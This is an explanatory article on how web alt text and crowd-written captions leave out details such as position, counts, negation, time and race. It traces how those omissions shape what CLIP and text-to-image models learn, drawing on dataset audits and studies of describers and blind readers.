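# How web captioning habits shape what image-generating models can be aligned to represent

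## Where do the words in image training data come from, and what does a model learn from them?

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Imagen are well-known early examples. Developers train such a model on a very large collection of pictures, each paired with text. From these pairs, the model learns which words go with which visible things. The text paired with a picture is its caption, regardless of who wrote it or why.

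Most captions in image training data were originally written for another purpose. A few collections have captions written specifically for them, such as MS-COCO, a research dataset of about 330,000 photographs that paid workers described. Paying for billions of descriptions isn't feasible, so developers turned to text already on the web, especially alt text, which web authors attach to images for people who cannot see them. Aligning a text-to-image model means adjusting it so that its pictures fit what people asked for and would accept as a fair depiction. How far that can succeed depends partly on what web authors wrote about their pictures and what they left out.

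### What alt text is for

Alt text sits in the code of a web page, and most visitors never see it. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main uses. Screen readers speak it aloud to visually impaired people, and search engines use it to index the page without analysing the picture. Browsers also display it when an image fails to load. Online shops commonly put the product's name there because shoppers will search for that name.

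None of these purposes requires a full description of the picture, and some require leaving out its appearance. *Image Alt Text Accessibility Best Practices* tells web authors to describe the information an image conveys, not how it looks. For a chart, they should write that revenue grew by 23% in the third quarter, not "Blue and green bar chart". When an image works as a link, Washington State University's *Alt Text Attribute Not Set* requires text about the link's action or destination instead of the image's content. So if a photograph of a woman wearing a headset leads to a help page, the right alt text is something like "Contact support". That is what a blind visitor needs, but it is worse than useless as a training caption because it pairs a woman's face with a phrase about customer service and mentions nothing visible in the photograph.

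Even if every author followed the accessibility rules exactly, captions would still be full of gaps, so careless authors are only part of the problem.

Many websites still have missing or poor alt text. WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, tests the home pages of the million most popular sites every year. In *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*, Wissiak reports that in February 2026, 53.1% of pages had at least one image without alt text, and 10.8% of existing alt texts were questionable or repetitive. Typical examples are the word "image", a file name, or a copy of the text next to the picture. Lancaster and Cutmore (2026), in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, add that the average home page now has 66.6 images and that more than one in four of them has missing, questionable or repetitive alt text. The share of images without alt text has fallen slightly from 18.5% a year earlier (WebAIM,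 2025), but their number keeps growing because pages contain more images.

Popular home pages are a special sample of the web. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025) uses a broader one, a monthly crawl of 17 million sites that includes inner pages. In that crawl, 13–14% of images have no alt attribute and another 30% have an empty one, which is the correct way to label a decorative image. About 20% of images have alt text of ten characters or fewer, and only around 1% have alt text that reaches a hundred characters. "Woman in red coat at bus stop" is 29 characters long and still omits her age, her skin colour, the weather, the street and what she is doing. About 8.5% of alt texts end in a file extension such as ".jpg", probably because publishing software inserted the file name.

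In *Multimodal datasets*, an early audit of web-scraped image data, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) call the web's alt text "a vast wasteland". They cite research on sites that stuffed the field with poor text to improve their search ranking, and other work that found stereotyped or offensive descriptions in it. Bad alt text matters more for a training set than missing alt text, because a picture with misleading text may well be collected, while one without any is left out.

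### From web page to dataset

LAION, a non-profit organisation, built the best-documented collection of this kind, and each step of the process determined which words stayed in it. The raw material came from Common Crawl, a public archive whose roughly monthly snapshots each contain about three billion web pages.

Schuhmann and colleagues searched the code of these pages for image tags with alt text. A language detector then sorted the texts into English, other languages, and those it could not classify, which were mostly short texts such as product and place names, with some search keywords and product tags. The team then downloaded the images and discarded every pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, along with redundant and suspicious files.

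The largest cut used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers of the same length, and it has learned to make the lists similar when the picture and text belong together. Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs. The remaining 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English, became LAION-5B.

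Other builders use much the same method with different settings. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP filtering, compares LAION with DataComp, another large web-scraped collection, which keeps the 30% of its pairs that score highest. DataComp's builders also discard pairs that their classifiers flag as sexual or toxic, while LAION's attached warning labels to such pairs and let users decide whether to keep them. LAION's builders did try to filter out illegal content, but links to suspected child sexual abuse material were later found in the dataset, and LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the clean-up removed 2,236 links by matching them against lists of known illegal files, and left about 5.5 billion pairs.

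Filtering by CLIP score removes much of the worst text, since a file name or "Contact support" is unlikely to match the picture, but it does little to remove captions that leave things out. The score rises when the words present fit the image, so a short caption that fits can pass however much it omits. Among the sample pairs that Schuhmann and colleagues print, the first result of a search for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset has the caption "sun snow dog", which passed the filter because all three words fit the image.

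The method is also circular, because CLIP itself learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected largely from the web. One of the people who built that collection explained, in a reply that Birhane and colleagues quote, that the texts were usually a title joined to a description, using whatever was available. CLIP therefore scores matches based on how earlier web authors described images, and the filter is more likely to keep new pairs that follow the same habits.

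### Two ways of learning from the same pairs

CLIP is a contrastive model, which means that it learns by telling right pairings from wrong ones. In each training step it receives a batch of, say, N pictures and their N captions, and computes the similarity s(i, j) between every picture i and every caption j. Training then adjusts the model to reduce, for each picture,

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

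where τ is a number that controls how sharply the model must separate right from wrong. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true caption among all N on offer. A second term does the same in the other direction, picking the right picture for each caption.

The method is appealing because it needs no hand-made labels. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, CLIP raised the accuracy of models that had not trained on the test's own labelled pictures from 11.5% to 76.2%. But in training, the model only has to pick out the right caption from the others in the batch. Noticing a dog and some snow is nearly always enough to match a photograph to the caption "sun snow dog". Identifying the dog's breed helps only if other captions mention breeds, or if the breed correlates with a word they do mention. Such correlations are important for pictures of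 people. If most photographs captioned "engineer" show men, then a male face is useful evidence for the word "engineer", even if no caption mentions the man's sex.

A text-to-image model learns from image-caption pairs how to turn words into pictures. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model trained on parts of LAION-5B. During training, the program adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise using the caption as a clue. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, guided by the user's prompt. Over billions of examples, the model learns to approximate a probability distribution, p(image | caption), which describes how likely each possible picture is given the caption.

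A picture cannot leave things open in the way a sentence can. A bus in a photograph has some colour whether or not the caption mentions it. Write a for such an attribute, and the distribution splits into two parts:

p(image | caption) = Σₐ p(a | caption) × p(image | a, caption)

The first factor is where the gaps in captions do their work. If the caption does not settle the attribute, the model has to take p(a | caption) from the pictures that carried the same or similar captions. Suppose that 1,000 training pictures show city buses, that 600 of the buses are red, and that every caption is just "city bus". A model that has learned the distribution perfectly will draw a red bus for that prompt six times in ten. Now keep the same 1,000 pictures, but let half of the authors with red buses write "red city bus" instead. Only 700 pictures still have the bare caption, 300 of them with a red bus,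 and the share falls to 43%. Nothing about the buses or the photographs has changed, only what some people thought worth writing down. (Real models blur the effect, since they treat "red city bus" and "city bus" as related phrases.)

The prompt "city bus" is thus underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the image must show. Almost every prompt is underspecified in dozens of ways, most of which nobody minds, but people do mind when the prompt leaves open a person's sex, race or age.

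There is decent evidence that trained models fill such gaps roughly as the formula suggests. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier, smaller LAION collection. They used automatic detectors to find nearly 200 million people in its pictures, labeled each person's perceived gender with a classifier, and counted how often each gender appeared with each category of person in the alt text. A linear fit on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the collection. The labels are a machine's guesses about appearance, mostly in two categories, and a linear fit does not prove cause. Still, that is a large share for simple counts to predict, and the remaining 30–40% could include distortions the models add.

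### Three habits of caption writers

Accidental gaps in captions may average out in a large enough collection, but habitual ones do not, because many writers omit the same things in the same situation.

A caption writer might put "Mechanic checks the brakes" under a photograph of a man. Under a photograph of a woman doing the same job, many writers would put "Female mechanic checks the brakes". Linguists call the second category marked, because its members get a special word, and the first unmarked, because the general word seems to cover it. The unmarked default is the kind of person or thing that readers take the general word to mean when they are told nothing more. This habit leaves fewer pictures of women captioned with "mechanic" alone, so the pictures from which a model learns the unqualified word are more uniformly male than the profession is.

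The caption "Sun snow dog" shows a different habit. It does not mention the colour of the dog's coat or what the dog is doing, presumably because anyone who looks at the picture can see both. Properties that are visible in a picture but absent from its caption are omitted attributes. A writer can leave them out without favouring one group over another, but the model still gets fewer chances to connect "rolling" or "brown" with what they look like.

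Captions also use euphemisms, which replace the plain name of a thing with a softer or less direct one. A clothing shop writes "Curvy model in summer dress" where a blunter writer would call the wearer fat. An image model trained on that picture and caption learns something about "curvy". It learns about "fat" from other pictures, captioned by people who were willing to use the word and may have meant it with contempt. Unlike the dog's coat, the attribute does appear in the caption, but under a different name from the one a user may later type.

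Developers can address these habits by changing the captions, for instance by having another model write new ones, or they can keep the captions and adjust the finished generator. The second approach, called reward tuning, trains the generator further to produce images that score higher with a reward model. This separate model grades an image together with its prompt, and has usually learned to do so from people's preferences. People hope reward tuning will correct what the captions got wrong, because those who supply the preferences look at the image itself and can object to things no caption writer thought to mention.

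## What do people leave out when they describe a picture, and does more data make up for it?

How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this gap reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* and measured it in about a trillion words of web text from 2006. In that text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, and "was late" is fifteen times as common as "was on time".

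Gordon and Van Durme studied programs that gather general knowledge by counting statements in text. One of these, Knext, extracted the claim that a person may have eyes more than 930,000 times, and that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. Nearly everyone has a spleen, but few people have reason to write about it.

They attribute the gap to people leaving out what readers already know or can work out, and preferring to write about what interests others. Writers are more likely to mention a pencil's colour if it is blue than if it is yellow. Interest can far outweigh frequency. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 101,000 times and aeroplanes 83 times, yet plane crashes appear more than twice as often in the web text. But rarity alone doesn't determine what people mention. Writers mention brown hair quite often, but leave out a scratch on someone's left arm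 because it is trivial, even though it is unusual.

Long texts partly make up for what people leave out, because writers often imply what they take for granted. Hardly anyone writes about "the man with two legs", but "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two. A caption of five or ten words has little room for such hints.

### Why captions should be worse

Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, argued in 1975 that people in conversation follow unstated rules, or maxims. They give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have grounds for (quality), stick to what matters (relevance) and try to be clear (manner). *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) applies these maxims to captions and predicts that four kinds of information will be scarce: where things are relative to each other, how many there are,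 what is absent, and what happens before or after the moment in the picture.

Most people would describe a photograph of a cat to the left of a dog as "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" is just as true, but it suggests that the arrangement matters, and it leaves unclear whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. People mention position more readily when one thing is smaller and easier to move than the other, as in "a poster above a bed", though hardly anyone would write "a bed under a poster".

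Caption writers often leave out numbers because counting takes effort and few readers care whether a group of cats has six members or seven. They leave out what happens over time because they either know too little or would be stating the obvious, as in "and after, the ball will fall" under a photograph of a boy throwing a ball. They are least likely to mention what is absent. A picture of a cat and a dog lacks parrots, bicycles and countless other things, so a writer would need a reason to pick one of them.

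In conversation, the topic can give people a reason to mention where things are. If a family has just adopted the cat, its distance from the dog is worth mentioning. Crowd workers who describe strangers' photographs have no such topic. The purpose of the web page gives alt-text writers one, but a shop that sells dog beds has little reason to mention where the cat is.

### How much goes missing

*A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives an early, rough estimate of how much captions leave out. It used 500 Flickr photographs that crowd workers had labelled densely, with about 100,000 labels in all. On average, a photograph contained 8.04 main objects, and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them. Captions therefore omitted about two thirds of the main objects, which is a lot even without counting missing colours, positions or numbers.

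What people leave out of captions follows patterns. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared MS-COCO's captions with separate labels of the objects in each picture. Captions mentioned the kind of object they left out most often about half as often as it appeared, and for many kinds of object, the unmentioned examples were mostly small or medium-sized. Captions also left out typical properties. For example, one described a scooter as yellow, but yellow bananas were called only "bananas".

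A program that learns to label pictures from such captions learns to predict what a person would mention, which is a different thing from what is there. Misra and colleagues therefore split the prediction into two parts. Let z be 1 if a thing is present in the picture and 0 if it is absent:

P(mentioned | image) = Σ_z P(mentioned | z, image) × P(z | image)

The last factor is about the picture, and the one before it is about what people think worth mentioning. Their network learned both from captions alone. It also predicted caption words somewhat better than the same kind of network without the split, raising mean average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, from 34.0 to 36.3 over 1,000 common words. So programs can partly correct for reporting bias when people leave things out in regular ways. But they need captions that do mention the thing, and for some kinds of information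 there are very few.

### Counting the four omissions

To estimate how few texts describe space, time, counts or negation, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of training text for keywords. For space they used "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", and for time "before" and "after". For counts they used the numbers from two to ten, as words and digits, and for negation "not" and "n't". They then checked by hand whether the words described something visible in 100 matches for each kind of information in each collection. "Jeans under $25", for example, contains a spatial word but no spatial relation. The table gives the resulting estimates as percentages of all texts.

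| Training text | Space | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, English part | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MS-COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input and reply in words. Their rows cover the mixed text that their developers trained them on. Another model wrote some of LLaVA's text.

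All four kinds are rare in LAION, the web-scraped collection. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of its captions, more than all four estimates combined. The hand-checking matters a good deal here because the raw search found number words in 8.8% of LAION captions, but only about a fifth of those were real counts of something in the picture.

These figures are rough because a hundred matches is a small sample and the keyword lists are short. The negation list omits "no" and "without", so "a cake without candles" would not count, although Kamath and colleagues did check samples for keywords they might have missed. Even if negation were several times more common than estimated, it would still be very rare.

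Only one in a thousand of LAION's 2.32 billion captions contains a genuine spatial relation, but that is still about 2.3 million captions, and one might expect that to be plenty.

### What models learn from so few examples

Kamath and colleagues then tested whether models could match pictures with the right description. The spatial test has 412 photographs of two household objects, each with four possible relations. The negation test has 800 pictures with four options each, and the counting test has 507 pictures containing two to ten objects. In the 200 questions about time, the model chooses between "before" and "after" an event. Pairs of human experts got everything right. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The CLIP row covers five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION.

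| Model | Space | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 26–31 | 43–64 | 12–13 | 52–59 |
| LLaVA-1.5, larger version | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo, best version | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Guessing | 25 | 11.1 | 25 | 50 |

CLIP scores close to chance on space and time. It does much better on counts, the most common of the four categories in its training data. However, the pictures used to test counting came from LAION, so the models may have already seen them.

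On negation, CLIP scores about half of what guessing would give, because the test penalises a model that ignores the word "not". For a picture of an empty, round white plate, the four captions might be "not white", "not round", "not empty" and "not wooden". Only the last is true, but a model that ignores "not" will pick one of the other three, since white, round and empty all fit the plate. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP's score on negated attributes was about 100 minus its score on plain ones. It recognises the attributes well but treats "not" as if it were missing from the caption.

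The closed models in the study, such as o1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested counting in nine newer models in October 2026, most of them at a low reasoning effort. All nine reliably counted up to four dots on a white background. On photographs with two to ten objects, they gave the exact number 59% (Grok 4.5) to 92% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. With 8 to 80 objects, the range fell to 11–52%. The two strongest Gemini models could count about 150 dots with 80% accuracy, so something other than the size of the number must make crowded photographs hard for them.

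*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder counting problem, in which mirrors and glass make one object appear several times. Humans scored 97.1 out of 100. The best of 40 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 36.5, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8. The task also requires working out which reflections belong to which object, so the low scores don't mean that models have got worse at plain counting. Neither study tests negation, which was the weakest point of the 2024 models.

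### More data and bigger models

If one caption in a thousand mentions position, ten times as many captions will contain ten times as many mentions. To test whether that is enough, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models trained on collections of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs. The models processed between 3 and 34 billion examples during training.

As models and data grew, errors fell steeply on ImageNet, the standard image classification test, but did not fall at all on spatial and temporal tests. Errors on negation fell very slightly, staying around 87%. Counting improved, but at a rate that would require several orders of magnitude more computation to reach human accuracy. When LLaVA-1.5 grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, its spatial score rose from 37.6 to 61.7, its negation score fell, and its other scores barely changed.

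The study's title claims that scale can't overcome pragmatics, which is more than these results show. The curves describe one family of models on one kind of web data, and Kamath and colleagues say that such trends may not hold at much larger scales. By 2024, o1 had nearly closed the gaps in spatial and temporal reasoning on their tests. Its developer has not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size and how much from data collected for the purpose.

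Scale clearly did help when Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models that had never seen a picture for the typical colours of objects. Small models did about as well as counting which colour words come before the object's name in books, and one of them ranked green as the likeliest colour for bananas. For objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, counting words gave the right colour 44% of the time, while the biggest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM reached 82% and 81% after seeing five examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may pick up on longer contexts or on words like "most". Alt text, unlike books, has very little of either.

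### Why models learn "yellow" anyway

Colour appears to be subject to reporting bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books. They also asked crowd workers how often 521 common objects have each of eleven colours. Among objects with one typical colour, only 5.6% of mentions in the books had a colour word directly in front, compared with 20.3% for objects such as shirts and cars that can be any colour. Models trained only on text picked up this bias. CLIP, which also learns from pictures, was less affected.

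Leaving "yellow" out of banana captions does even less harm to a text-to-image model. Suppose 1,000 training pictures show bananas, 900 yellow and 100 green. Nobody writes "yellow", but the captions of 80 green ones say "green banana". That leaves 920 pictures captioned just "banana", and 900 of these, or 98%, show yellow fruit. The model will therefore draw a yellow banana when the prompt doesn't mention a colour, which is what nearly everyone wants. It can learn the word "yellow" from captions of taxis and raincoats.

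This second step works because colour words combine in a regular way. As Kamath and colleagues point out, black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and use it for the other. "Before" has no such shared visible feature, since a photograph taken before a haircut shows long hair and one taken before a storm shows a calm sky. "Not" is even harder to learn, because a dog that is not brown can be any other colour. For such words, a model has to learn a rule from examples that look nothing alike, and captions provide very few of them.

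Counts fall somewhere in between. Three cats and three cups have something in common, and captions mention numbers more often than the other three kinds of information. CLIP's results fit this intermediate position fairly well.

Leaving a detail out of captions can be harmless only if the model's default is acceptable when a prompt doesn't specify that detail, and if the model can learn the word elsewhere for users who do ask for it. Omitting "yellow" from a caption of a banana meets both conditions. With a person's race, gender or disability, people disagree about which default is acceptable.

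### Would other languages help?

Most of this evidence comes from English, and speakers of other languages notice different things. According to *JEEM* and related work, culture explains part of the difference because it affects how specific a word people choose, how much weight they give the background and which objects they leave out.

*JEEM* (2025) covers four Arabic dialects. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) argues that models trained mostly on English text lean towards the details that stand out to English speakers.

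In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) took captions of the same 3,600 pictures in seven languages, translated them all into English, and listed the objects, attributes and relations in each. Three captions in three different languages contained 46% more objects, 66% more relations and 67% more attributes than three captions in one language. Any two languages shared only 63% of their objects and 40% of their relations. Much of what the other languages added to English was background objects, parts of things, colours, sizes and remarks about perspective.

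Captions written in other languages can improve a model. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) translated 128 million web captions into English and filtered the image-caption pairs again. English captions make up about a third of the raw pool, but they dominate the pairs that score highest before translation. After translation, captions from other languages made up most of the top pairs. A CLIP model trained on these pairs was 4.2% more accurate on average at recognising everyday objects from around the world. The largest gain was 5.5%, on photographs from Africa.

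Kamath and colleagues tested a model from this project on their four skills. Compared with a CLIP model of the same size trained on LAION's English captions, it scored lower on space (27.4 against 30.6), time (51.5 against 58.5) and especially counting (23.3 against 43.4). It scored slightly higher on negation (15.5 against 11.5), but still below chance. They conclude that speakers of all languages leave out this kind of information.

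The comparison can't support a claim that strong. The multilingual model learned from a pool of 128 million pairs and the other model from about 2 billion, so the difference in size could easily hide a benefit from training on more languages. Ye and colleagues also found that relations between objects, including spatial ones, vary a great deal from one language to another. The case for a universal omission is stronger for negation and time, because Grice's reasons for leaving them out apply equally to, say, a Japanese speaker and a French speaker, neither of whom would list the things absent from a picture.

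### Asking people for more

People can describe all four things when asked. Kamath and colleagues showed this with 100 photographs from MS-COCO and four sets of instructions for paid online workers. Three sets came from MS-COCO itself, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the collection behind Molmo. The LLaVA and PixMo instructions ask for the number of objects and their positions. Kamath and colleagues wrote the fourth, which asks for all four kinds of information. Captions had to have at least eight words, with no upper limit. The table gives the number of captions, out of 100, that contained each kind.

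| Information | MS-COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Kamath and colleagues' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Because the pictures were the same each time, the differences most likely came from the instructions. The request also had to be specific, since workers who had to give numbers and positions gave more of them but did not mention time more often. Asking for everything at once may also be less effective, since the fourth set produced fewer spatial descriptions than PixMo's.

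When people have to write longer captions, they write more of what they were already inclined to mention. In a smaller test, workers described 50 of the photographs under the MS-COCO instructions, with a minimum of 50 words. Ten captions mentioned positions and 25 gave counts, about double the earlier rates, but none contained negation or mentioned time.

Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to collect enough of these captions to train a model, so they tested indirectly whether such captions would help. They trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions and answers, not from the new captions. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4, compared with 50.7 after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain was real but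 small, and other groups have achieved larger gains with data made for one particular skill.

### Is the data to blame, or the training?

Some researchers think that captions are the lesser problem and that contrastive training is too easy, since a model can nearly always match a picture to its caption by the main objects alone. One proposed remedy is to add hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ from the right one in a single respect. "The white road and the paved house" is a hard negative for a picture of a paved road and a white house. Another remedy is to compute the training loss separately for regions of the picture, so that a good match for the whole image can't hide errors in the parts. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) also blames the training method for failures on negation, on the grounds that models still fail after training on captions that contain it.

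Kamath and colleagues put more weight on the captions than on the model's design, and their counting experiment supports them because it changed the training examples but not the design. Their comparison between models is weaker evidence. Molmo beats CLIP and has more counts and positions in its training text, but it also learns differently, by producing words instead of matching them to pictures. They also concede that the design may matter, because captions that mention a position or a time tend to do so after the main content, and a contrastive model can match the picture without using those last words.

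*Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) combined fuller captions with hard negatives. A language model suggested objects that a caption had probably left out, and a detector checked that they were in the picture. An image model then repainted each object with a new property, which gave pairs such as a blue boat and a red boat in the same scene. The new captions supplied the missing attributes, and the two examples in each pair served as hard negatives for each other. CLIP models trained on this material got better at telling which attribute belongs to which object, and improved further as the amount grew. Adding more of the original data did not produce this improvement. Because the method adds words and hard negatives together, the results don't show which of them caused the gains.

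The dispute seems less deep than it looks. No training method can teach "before" from captions that never use the word, and making a hard negative by swapping "before" for "after" requires a caption that contains one of them. But scarcity alone doesn't explain CLIP's results. CLIP learned almost nothing about space from the perhaps 2.3 million LAION captions that describe a genuine spatial relation, while about 9,000 counting examples were enough to change LLaVA's score.

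Text-to-image diffusion models aren't trained to choose between captions, so they can't take the shortcut that contrastive training allows. But Stable Diffusion processes prompts through the text half of a CLIP model, and any distinction lost there is hard for the rest of the system to recover. Changing the training method also doesn't supply the details that caption writers left out.

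## How do describers handle race, gender and disability?

Crowd workers who describe photographs of people often mention gender but rarely mention race. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, Dutch and German descriptions of 1,014 photographs from Flickr30K, a research collection with five crowdsourced sentences per picture. In all three languages, the two most common openings were "A man" and "A woman". In English, they began 1,127 of the 5,070 descriptions. The ordinary noun for an adult in these languages specifies gender, so leaving it out takes effort. Mentioning race or disability usually takes an extra word, which writers add only when something gives them a reason.

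### Who gets an adjective

Whether describers mention race or ethnicity depends on who is in the picture. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (2016), van Miltenburg examined all 697 pictures whose descriptions contain the word "baby". They showed 504 white babies, 66 Asian babies and 36 Black babies, and the rest showed no baby or fitted none of these groups. Van Miltenburg then searched for phrases such as "Asian baby" and "white baby", and found racial or ethnic labels for five of the white babies (about 1%), three of the Asian babies (about 5%) and four of the Black babies (about 11%). Describers also agreed more about the Asian and Black babies. Where anyone used a label, an average of three in five describers did so for an Asian baby and two in five for a Black baby, but never more than one in five for a white baby.

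Twelve pictures are a small sample, and the search would miss "a Black infant", but a much larger count found a similar pattern. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky paid workers to judge the skin colour and apparent gender of 28,315 people in MS-COCO photographs, and searched the captions for racial terms. They estimate that caption writers used such a term for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, 18 times the rate. When writers did call someone white, the same caption also mentioned a person of another race 26.9% of the time.

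The Dutch and German workers behaved much like the English-speaking ones. They often labelled people who were not white, and called someone white only to distinguish them from someone else in the picture. The English descriptions contained five exceptions. Van Miltenburg and colleagues attribute the pattern to markedness: describers treat white as the unmarked default because white people are the majority in all three countries. They add that "blonde" and "brunette" can mark someone as white indirectly.

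If that explanation is right, the default should change with the describer, and some evidence suggests it does. In earlier work that van Miltenburg and colleagues cite, English-speaking workers called a woman with a camera "Asian", while Chinese workers called her "middle-aged". In a pilot, Japanese workers describing MS-COCO pictures wrote "foreign" and "overseas" so often that the organisers changed the instructions to stop them.

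Describers may mention ethnicity for reasons other than markedness. They do so when people wear traditional dress, whether they are Scotsmen in kilts or dancers from South-East Asia. Some may have been looking for something to write about a dull picture, since workers can lose their payment if a description is too general.

Crowd workers also guess at what a photograph doesn't show. One Flickr30K photograph shows a bald man with crossed arms facing a blond woman. In three of its five descriptions, a boss or manager is dealing with an employee, and in two of those the woman is the subordinate. Van Miltenburg found similar guesses about where people come from, how they are related and what they do for a living. Describers called dark-skinned people African-American regardless of where the photograph was taken, and assumed that older people near children were their parents. The collection's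 creators had hoped for descriptions based on the image alone.

Some captions are plainly hostile. Zhao and colleagues checked MS-COCO's training captions against a list of profane words and found 1,691 instances, in 0.40% of the sentences, including racial slurs and sexist and homophobic language.

### What blind readers want to know

Some people who depend on alt text belong to the groups that describers find hardest to name. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users for *It's Complicated*. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, and eleven were transgender, non-binary or otherwise had a gender different from the one assigned at birth. Three belonged to both groups. Bennett found them through her contacts in the blind community, especially leaders of activist groups, so they were probably more comfortable talking about identity than most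 blind people.

They wanted to know more about people's appearance than they usually learn. Nineteen said this was especially important when a conversation was about identity, or about something like policing where identity matters. One Black man who is deaf and blind argued online with an activist, who told him he was talking to her the way men typically talk to women. He had not known she was a woman. Sophie, who is Indian, found out late that a colleague who complained about her pay was Black, and thought they might have talked about such things earlier if she had known. Others wanted to know whether the model advertising a hair product had hair like theirs.

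Yet most of them left this information out of their own descriptions. Twenty-one regularly described the photographs they posted. Of these, 20 usually mentioned what they were doing, 20 mentioned their clothing, and 17 mentioned things like white canes and guide dogs. Only three had a practice of mentioning their race, gender and disabilities to people they knew, and they did so only occasionally. The others assumed that their friends knew what they looked like. Most said they would include such details if the picture went with a talk about their identity. So even people who want this information in other people's captions follow Grice's maxim of quantity when they write their own.

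Nineteen participants also knew that others had misidentified them, usually by race or gender, and 13 said this had harmed them significantly. Those 13 included nine of the eleven transgender and non-binary participants, but only four of the 17 people of colour. Aqua, who teaches others to write image descriptions, had seen people misgender them in such descriptions and called it "pretty painful".

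Of the 25 participants, 24 preferred concrete visual details to identity labels when the describer cannot ask the person in the picture. They wanted skin tone instead of race, hair and clothing instead of gender, and a cane or wheelchair instead of a disability. Some still worried that "light" and "dark" feed colourism, which is prejudice based on shades of skin. Hoang asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who cannot perceive colour. Two participants thought that a sighted describer who has already made an assumption about someone's identity should share it, because blind readers otherwise get less information than sighted people do. Some did not want appearance in every description, since words can draw attention to something that a sighted person might barely notice.

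### Why Facebook's software left gender out

In 2016, Facebook introduced software that describes photographs within moments of their upload. It can't ask people how they identify, as a person writing alt text sometimes can. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, pieced together the software's rules from the company's research paper and public statements.

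Facebook had 30 people look through photographs from a random sample of 200,000 and pick three to ten prominent things in each. It took the 200 most frequent answers and removed 103, including all words for gender. It also dropped "young" and "happy" because it considered them too dependent on context, and "landmark" because it was hard for software to learn. It kept "baby", "beard" and "jewelry". The software normally named a thing only if it was at least 80% confident, but the threshold was higher for a few sensitive concepts, up to 98%. According to a company representative, race was apparently one of these, so the software could name it in principle.

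Facebook dropped gender because it considered gender "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph may show. The company also feared that wrong labels would insult the people in the pictures and embarrass blind users, who could not check a label before repeating it. It was thinking of Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas.

This caution made the descriptions very thin. The artist Lior Zalmanson ran the system on famous photographs, and it described a picture of President Kennedy's car in Dallas, taken moments before the assassination, as "Ten people, car."

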